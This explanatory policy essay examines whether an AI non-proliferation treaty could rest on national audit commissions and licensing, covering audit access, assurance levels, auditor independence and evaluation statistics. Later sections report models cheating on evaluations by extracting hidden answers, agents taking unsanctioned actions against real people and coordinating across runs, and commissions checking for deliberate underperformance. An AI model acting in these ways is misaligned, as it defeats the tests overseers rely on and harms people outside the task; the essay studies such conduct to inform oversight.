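# Can a non-proliferation treaty for advanced AI be built on audit commissions and government licensing?

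## The proposal and its parts

A non-proliferation treaty for advanced AI would be an agreement among states to keep the most dangerous AI systems from spreading. It could build on national institutions. In each country, expert bodies would audit powerful AI systems, and a government authority would grant or refuse permission to build and release them based on those audits. The treaty would require states to run this audit and licensing system and let others check it. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, whose inspectors also work from what national authorities record and report.

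As of early December 2026, no non-proliferation treaty for advanced AI exists. In September, six technology chiefs signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). AP also reports that Congress has no clear consensus on what a binding law should contain. The United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

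### The chain, link by link

First, for each area of danger, a standing expert body audits the AI system and the company behind it and reports to the licensing authority. "Audit commission" is a working term for such a body, and no published proposal appears to use it. The most similar proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy outline. Under it, the federal standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would each contribute their expertise to jointly set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. American rules already sort nuclear facilities and biological laboratories by hazard in a similar way. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would then test whether a company's protections match the hazard level of its model. The outline divides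 the writing of standards among specialists, and audit commissions would divide the examinations among them too.

A commission gives the licensing authority its findings on what the system can do, how well the company protects it, and how sure the examiners are. The authority then decides whether to grant, attach conditions to, suspend or refuse permission. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists three things a government could license: the hardware, the creation of a model and its dissemination. Whichever the government chooses, the license records who may do what, at which site and under which conditions.

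The state compiles these records into a declaration, a formal statement of what it has permitted and where. International inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site and look for activity that the state left out. They then report whether the state has complied. Other states decide on any punishment. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council. It proposes that states instead ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from a country that fails certification, and possibly ban exports of specialized chips to that country. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarizes a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a similar proposal. They want countries such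 as India, Japan and Brazil to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits.

Each body passes on less than it knows. A commission may know exactly how to make a model misbehave, while a foreign inspector may learn only that an audit took place. Some of this is deliberate, since Trager and colleagues have companies deal with domestic regulators because states with leading developers fear that an international body would leak their secrets. As a result, everyone abroad depends on the competence and honesty of the national authority.

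Parts of the chain already exist, but mostly without the handovers between them. AI companies employ people who do much the same work as treaty verification officers, but *The world has arms control regimes*, from Tech Policy Press, notes that these people answer to a board and a chief executive. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June after the company adjusted its safety protections. *America should not imprison frontier AI*, a commentary in Mint, treats this as the start of licensing in the United States, under rules that the government seemed to make up as it went.

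### Where the idea comes from

Most parts of the proposal appear together in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 30 May 2023. The institute is a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology. The text supports a statement, backed by many prominent AI experts, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

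Internationally, the institute wanted agreements similar to the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention to limit the spread of high-risk AI, and organizations like the IAEA. Nationally, it wanted auditing and licensing. Before a large training run, auditors would examine the developer's safety and security protocols. Before deploying any system above a set capability threshold, the developer would need approval. Like a drug maker, it would bear the burden of proving that the system poses no undue risk and that the benefits outweigh the harms. Monitoring would then continue for as long as the system was in use. The institute also wanted a ban on open publication of the most powerful systems unless they met strict requirements, and a pause on systems far beyond the state of the art.

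That text contains both national and international recommendations, but it does not make licensing a treaty obligation. Three months later, Trager and colleagues proposed extending a regime of standards, licensing and liability to the global level through an International AI Organization. The organization would certify states (not companies) that meet common oversight standards.

The institute has mostly pressed for the domestic half of the proposal. Its earlier paper *Policymaking In The Pause* had already called for third-party auditing, regulation of access to computing power and national AI agencies. In October 2023 the institute and the youth group Encode Justice sent members of Congress a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). It also signed a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI,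 2026). The signatories demand binding government standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum. They mention neither a license nor a treaty, although they would have had little reason to raise a treaty in a letter about a domestic bill.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Trager and colleagues instead define the term by danger, as a broadly useful model with capabilities sufficient to put public safety at risk. As the technology advances, the two definitions cover different models. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon this year could still do so in three years, after a dozen others had overtaken it, but a treaty that covered only the most capable models would no longer apply to it.

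Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. The finished numbers are called weights, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. Careful accounting can show that a laboratory is missing a kilogram of plutonium, but it can't detect the theft of weights in the same way, because the company still has the original file. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and these models are called open-weight models.

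Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) draws on the literature on treaty proposals to give two reasons why regulators care about compute. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some chance of detecting and counting it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26 FLOP.

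A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including harmful tasks. It might measure whether the model can break into a computer network or guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen. The licensing chain needs both compute thresholds and evaluations because they can be used at different times. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, so regulators can use a threshold to decide who must apply for a license. Evaluators can't test the model until at least part of its training is done.

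### Non-proliferation, caps and bans

Non-proliferation means stopping a technology from spreading to new holders while existing holders keep what they have. Aaron Scher describes nuclear non-proliferation in similar terms in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* A cap or ban, by contrast, binds everyone, including the leaders.

Many of the better-known AI treaty ideas would cap AI development. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a threshold that Scholefield and colleagues give as 10^21 FLOP. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year halt, which two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and switch to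 "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

The licensing chain falls between non-proliferation and a cap. It would require every member, including the leading powers, to license its own developers. This asks more of countries that already have advanced AI than non-proliferation strictly requires, but it would still let them go on building. The chain would become a cap if the treaty required authorities to refuse every application above some amount of compute. It would work as non-proliferation only if the licenses also controlled what happens to the weights after training, by requiring protection against theft and prohibiting open download without permission and unlicensed transfer abroad.

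*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an Oxford study, raises serious doubts about both non-proliferation and verified restrictions. It argues that AI may have characteristics that make non-proliferation less effective than it has been for nuclear weapons, and it finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This lack of precedent also matters for licensing, where a leading power would have to refuse a license to one of its own companies. The study suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty.

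Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear framework altogether because they think it inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-by-sector governance.

### Two meanings of "sector"

Horowitz and Kahn use "sector" to mean an area of use, such as medicine, finance or power grids. The word has the same meaning in plans for licensing. In a brief by the campaign group ControlAI, for example, a developer who wants to build an application on a licensed model must declare which sectors the application is for, and may still need approval from each sector's regulator.

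The word can also stand for an area of danger: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A treaty needs commissions for areas of danger. A general-purpose model has no area of use when training begins, and the same weights can later summarize patient records or search for flaws in banking software. A medical regulator who approves a diagnostic product learns little about what else the underlying model could do in other hands. Other states also have little reason to inspect how a country regulates its hospitals, whereas an engineered pathogen or self-spreading malware can reach them directly.

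Arms inspectors, who are used to checking whether a banned substance is present, would have to judge whether an AI capability is dangerous. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) contrasts sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

Dividing the audits by danger also partly answers an objection from Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues that the risks of frontier AI are too broad for any single licensing body to master. With separate commissions, virus experts would not have to judge malware. Ball also fears what political pressure, from the industry or from its opponents, would do to a body with so much power. Separate commissions don't resolve that concern, because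 one authority would still make the final decision.

Dividing the work among commissions causes a problem because dangers overlap. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in ways their handlers had not intended, the incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. A cyber commission might tolerate a model's hacking skill, assuming that people direct it, while a loss-of-control commission might tolerate the same model's occasional disobedience, assuming that it can do little damage. In this chain, the licensing authority has to read the two reports together.

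### An invented application

Suppose a company in country A applies to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. It has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second on average, including time spent waiting for data. Together they perform 10^5 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, training would take 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just under three days. It would pass 10^24, the level that Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Trager's proposal, in about seven hours, and Miotti and Wasil's cap in 25 seconds. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether this company faces an audit or an outright ban, and how many smaller developers must also apply.

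Under the licensing chain, the commissions could at first examine only the company's plans and security, since the model would not exist yet. Country A would grant a license to train with up to 10^26 FLOP and declare the site and the chips. About a month later there would be weights to test, and the company would apply for a release license. Meanwhile, the chips would be free, and another 29 days would be enough to train a second, undeclared model of the same size.

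Country B, which has no frontier developer but would share in the harm if something went wrong, gains from the proposal only under three conditions.

- **Audits must be informative.** A dangerous model and a harmless one have to produce different reports. If the commissions would have written the same thing either way, the license rests on nothing. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.
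- **Licenses must bind.** A company that receives a refusal must not be able to go ahead regardless, and country A must be prepared to refuse a company on which its economy or its army depends.
- **Outsiders must be able to check both.** Country B needs grounds to believe that the audit was honest and that the run stayed within its license, and it must get them without walking away with the weights. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines one workable scheme, which combines special-purpose verification hardware inside data centers with a mutually verified facility that can run computations on confidential data without exposing it. Somebody would first have to build both. Until then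 country B has country A's word and whatever its own intelligence services can find out.

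## Audit commissions: who examines, with what access, and who pays

In many industries that rely on outside auditors, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. AI developers have similar influence over the people who test their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate with each developer. They also need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, which gives them a reason to soften bad news.

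Brundage and colleagues propose stricter audits, in which independent experts with secure access to non-public information check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Nearly fifty people signed the paper, including Robert Trager and Dean Ball, though not all of them endorse every claim in it.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the invented company in country A has finished its 29-day training run and wants a license to release the model. The auditors first decide what to examine. Besides the model that the public will use, the company has others, such as research models with wider permissions and versions adapted for particular customers. Even an accurate audit of the public model could give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its chips and how it makes decisions,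 and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

Auditors also need access to the model. With "black-box" access, they can send it inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and "white-box" access lets them see everything, including the weights. Auditors also need a version without safety filters, to see how much harm the model could do if the filters failed. They would also read incident reports and records of who approved what, interview staff, and check the company's account of its computing power against the logs.

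All of this exposes trade secrets, so the auditors might work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Ideally, they would run their tests in a sealed computing environment, where they could not take anything out and the company could not watch them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditors assume the worst, as financial auditors already may.

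Before testing, the auditors write down their questions and what would count as a pass, so that they can't adjust the standard once they see the results. They repeat some of the company's own tests, try to break its protections, and confirm that they are testing the model that customers will get. The company promises not to train on the test questions. Even a well-run audit can reach the wrong conclusion if its tests are unreliable.

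The company then sees a draft and can correct factual errors. Its objections go into the final record, and an arbitrator settles any remaining disputes. The finished report gives the audit's scope, anything the auditors left out and why, and their conclusions, reasoning and level of confidence.

Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. In the licensing chain, the licensing authority would always need the full version. Their proposal doesn't include foreign inspectors among the readers, so a treaty would have to add them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, set a precedent for handling the secrets involved when it read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether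 the redactions were reasonable. An inspector from country B could do the same without taking the secrets back to country B.

The last step is follow-up, because a company can change a model's filters or give it new tools within days, after which the audit may no longer describe the product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when one of those conditions changes. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, examine each new release or serious incident as it happens, and monitor the model's behavior automatically in between. Experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new audit, but a licensing authority would have to choose a rule anyway because it needs to know when a license stops being valid.

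### Three commissions and one model

Suppose country A divides the work among commissions for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. The biology commission would question the unfiltered model with help from people who have handled dangerous pathogens. It would have to keep its questions secret even from other auditors, since good test questions and answers on bioweapons can help someone build a weapon. The cyber commission would give the model hacking tools and a practice network to attack. The loss-of-control commission would probably spend less time on the product and more time inside the company, reading logs of what the company's own AI agents did and looking for signs that a model had deliberately underperformed in tests.

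All three commissions could miss the risk of theft. The cyber commission examines whether the model can break into other people's systems, not whether a thief could break into the company's. Every commission's finding depends on the company's security, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the commissions approved. Brundage and colleagues treat information security as a separate risk category. A treaty that aims to stop dangerous models from spreading would need a commission for it too.

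A user can also spread a harmful project over several accounts, so that each request looks innocent. A commission that tests one conversation at a time would miss this. A commission that sees only the biological work would also miss a plan that combines it with breaking into a laboratory's ordering system.

If the biology commission tests the model in March and the cyber commission tests an updated version in May, nobody has tested the version that goes on sale in June. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor to coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. In country A, the lead auditor could freeze one version of the model for all the commissions to test, and check that somebody had examined each of the company's other models.

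### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A higher level means more access, more time and less reliance on what the company tells the auditors. The costs are their rough estimates, and the readiness dates are what they expected in January 2026. The dates for the two highest levels assume large investments.

| Level | Length | What auditors could still miss | Cost | Ready |
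|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
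| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The highest level is meant for treaty use, among other things. Brundage and colleagues call its results "treaty-grade" and say the United States and China may need it to verify that both keep to shared safety standards. At this level, several audit teams would work independently and inspect sites without warning. They would take sample chips apart to look for tampering and pay rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Governments would probably have to take part, and some of the auditors might have to come from other countries. Brundage and colleagues judged all of this infeasible at the time of writing.

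The gap matters if the invented company uses its idle chips to train a second, undeclared model. Auditors at AAL-2 would probably miss it, because they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors at AAL-3 should find it if they can account for all the computing power, but they still assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. An ally of country A might accept those assumptions, but a rival that suspects the government of helping the company to cheat would want AAL-4. A treaty signed in the next year or so would therefore have to rely on audits that a suspicious government has good reason to doubt.

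### Government institute, private firm or industry body

A commission could be a government institute, an accredited private firm, or an industry body under a regulator. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared government involvement in nine American audit regimes, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. Governments tended to be more involved when accidents could badly hurt outsiders, when experts understood the risks poorly, and when the audit was expensive or exposed sensitive information. In aviation, public officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only supervise them.

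Advanced AI looks more like aviation on these measures, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of security and management. The argument rests on this resemblance to aviation. The study describes how existing regimes divide the work but doesn't measure whether the division prevents accidents. It also covers only domestic audits, so it offers no direct evidence on what would satisfy a foreign government.

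Expertise in testing frontier models for safety is scarce everywhere. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for organizations that specialize in it. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees. Stein and colleagues think that a public auditor in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep them, and worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. They prefer private auditors whom the government accredits and can punish.

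A government institute has an advantage in biology and cyber, where the most useful knowledge of threats is often classified. Private firms can sign confidentiality agreements, but developers may worry that an auditor who works for several competitors will accidentally reveal their secrets.

An industry body is a compromise. FINRA, which polices American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is private but can punish its members. Brundage and colleagues like this kind of hybrid because it can pay better than the government and still enforce rules. Because the industry could come to run such a body, they want an AI version to draw many of its board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

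Two countries may disagree about whether an auditor is independent. Within country A, a government institute is probably the auditor least beholden to the company. Country B has less reason to trust the institute, because it belongs to the government whose honesty is in question, and that government may want its leading AI company to succeed. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members of the body that supervises auditors. A treaty could apply the same arrangement to the audit commissions themselves, if country A were willing to let foreigners see what the commissions see.

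*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) relies most heavily on private auditors. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers, and these bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Joining would be voluntary, but developers who joined and met a higher standard of care would be protected from certain lawsuits when customers misused their models. Ball would certify companies rather than models, because developers now update models almost weekly and a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date.

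Ball's plan wouldn't require the government to hire hundreds of specialists, and it would allow different auditing methods to be tried side by side. It also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But the plan is voluntary, so it can't support a license that every developer must hold, and developers who can choose among certifiers have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. A field experiment in India offers evidence on how much that matters.

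### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

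Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions to the new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The flat rate of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of a proper audit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

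Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

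The factories also cut their pollution under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. AI audits would need a similar threat of penalties, because a developer who knows that the authority will grant the license anyway has little reason to fix the problems an honest auditor finds.

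Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. The licensing authority could charge each applicant a fixed fee and pay the commissions itself, whatever they found. The audits would cost little compared with training. The invented company's run uses 100,000 chips for about 694 hours, or 69.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Three audits at AAL-2, one for each commission, would cost $3 million or more, roughly 2 percent of that. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers or through an industry levy. They don't recommend a particular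 model, but they wanted progress on replacing direct payment by the end of 2026.

Without central payment, AI auditors would struggle to meet even the usual standards of independence. In other fields, auditors start to worry when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. Six companies have signed the White House accord. If one firm audited all six for equal fees and had no other clients, each company would supply almost 17 percent of the firm's income.

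Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A biology commission might find only two or three qualified teams in the world, and a developer could cultivate relationships with all of them.

The rate of repeat checks would have to rise too. If each false report has a 20 percent chance of a repeat check, and a check always exposes it, an auditor who files *n* false reports gets caught at least once with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. An audit team in Gujarat could handle up to 15 factories a year, so a team that falsified every report would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 percent, chance of being caught. For an AI auditor with three clients, the chance would be only 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. To raise it to 96 percent, the authority would have to repeat about two-thirds of the audits. That may be affordable with so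 few frontier developers, but it would take up many of the same scarce experts. Even with more money and staff, the authority couldn't compare two audits as directly as two laboratories' measurements of the same pollutant, because there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

### Who checks the auditors

A US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), already reviews the work of private financial auditors. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It inspects a selection of each large firm's audits and publishes how many were deficient, meaning the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinion. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

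The inspections have found many deficient audits. The PCAOB put the deficiency rate across all the firms it inspected at 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a rate of 66 percent for audits of brokerage firms in 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before. A deficient audit means that investors had less reason to trust the company's accounts than they thought. It doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

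The largest firms have recently done much better. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The two smaller firms in the same set of reports, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34 and 33 percent.

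George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four improved that much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have put the rate at 14 to 17 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 percent in a single year. Over the same period, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB's new chair and his chief of staff both used to work for Ernst & Young.

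Kramer suspects that the board removed findings after the firms objected, but he admits this is speculation. The law keeps the firms' objections confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether the auditors improved or the regulator became more lenient. Country B would face the same uncertainty if country A's commissions suddenly began to report fewer problems. A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by giving foreign inspectors both the draft and final findings, with the reason for each change.

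### What exists in December 2026

The White House accord of September 29 is the closest American arrangement to a national audit system. CNA (2026) reports that officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on December 3 to set deadlines. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and an independent committee of each board should meet to review compliance.

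The companies therefore choose their own auditors, as the factories did under Gujarat's old rules. CNA's account of the White House statement doesn't mention anyone outside the companies who would receive the auditor's report. The auditors are due to start a month before the companies must have minimum standards, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against except each company's own promises.

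Two bills in California address who may audit AI developers. A 2025 draft of SB 813 resembled Ball's plan. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither approach would stop a developer from choosing the auditor it prefers.

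Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent outside evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

For a treaty, the largest gap in outside auditing is in China. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that an outside party had tested before its release. Chinese law requires companies to store important data inside the country and to get government approval before sending it abroad, and American rules restrict Chinese access to AI technology. Unless both governments changed those rules, American and Chinese auditors could examine only their own countries' developers in any depth, and each government would have to decide how much to trust the other's auditors.

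## What an audit can establish about a model

Even an auditor that every government trusts can report only what tests and records can show. A commission might tell the licensing authority that a model has a dangerous ability, or that the commission looked for one and found none. Or it might conclude that the company's protections, such as filters and monitoring, prevent users from accessing a dangerous ability.

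Auditors can prove that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one or that its protections hold, because one good demonstration is enough. To prove that the ability is absent, they would have to rule out every prompt, tool and amount of effort that might bring it out, and proving that the protections hold would mean ruling out every method of attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. A licensing authority that wants to approve a release needs these last two findings, which tests support least well.

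### What a success proves, and what a failure doesn't

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and no earlier model had finished it. The three successes show that the model can carry out such an attack, even though it failed in the other seven runs.

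The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defenses.

The failures in the same evaluation were harder to interpret. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, which focused on the computer systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness on industrial systems. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 runs and the company network simulation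 in 6 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to show how much the model had improved. A true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent could plausibly produce 3 successes in 10, and a rate from about 26 to 88 percent could produce 6. Still, a commission's April report that the model couldn't finish the industrial simulation would have been out of date within weeks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, attributes part of a public disagreement about the model's hacking skills to some testers having used the weaker early version, which had the same name. A license would therefore have to identify the exact weights that the commission tested.

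A model's score also depends on how long the auditors let it work. AISI measures this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and scores were still rising at that limit. It caps a separate set of shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time.

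### Three answers from one evaluation

METR ran into a different difficulty in June 2026, when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) chose to score those attempts.

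| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

There are arguments for each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is a skill that a cyber commission would want to know about. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

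METR nevertheless judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. If a commission did the same, part of the evidence for the license would come from the applicant. A treaty would also need a common scoring rule, because without one, honest commissions in two countries could publish time horizons for the same model that differ by a factor of more than 20.

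### A thousand clean runs

Suppose the loss-of-control commission in country A runs the invented company's model 1,000 times and never sees it go beyond its instructions. Let *p* be the true chance of a failure in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the tests can't exclude with 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* this value is close to 3/*n*.

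If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3 percent (3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence). A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the commission would need about three million clean runs. That may be possible for short questions with automatic scoring, but it is much harder when each run is a long attack on a simulated network. AISI's evaluations of Mythos Preview used ten runs per network. Ten clean runs leave an upper limit of 26 percent (from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few runs).

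A clean record over a few test runs proves little about a model. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people, in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent, so a commission couldn't clear any of the five on this evidence.

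The runs were not independent, either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. When one run can influence the next, auditors learn less from 1,000 runs than from 1,000 independent trials, and the 3/*n* limit is too low.

### Why tests are not a sample of real use

The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble the trials. A commission can't sample future uses at random, as a pollster samples voters from a register, because they haven't happened yet. Customers will connect the model to tools that the auditors didn't have, and some people will search for a request that gets past its protections. Once they find one, they can repeat it, so a failure that occurred in one test out of a thousand could happen almost every time for people who are trying to cause it.

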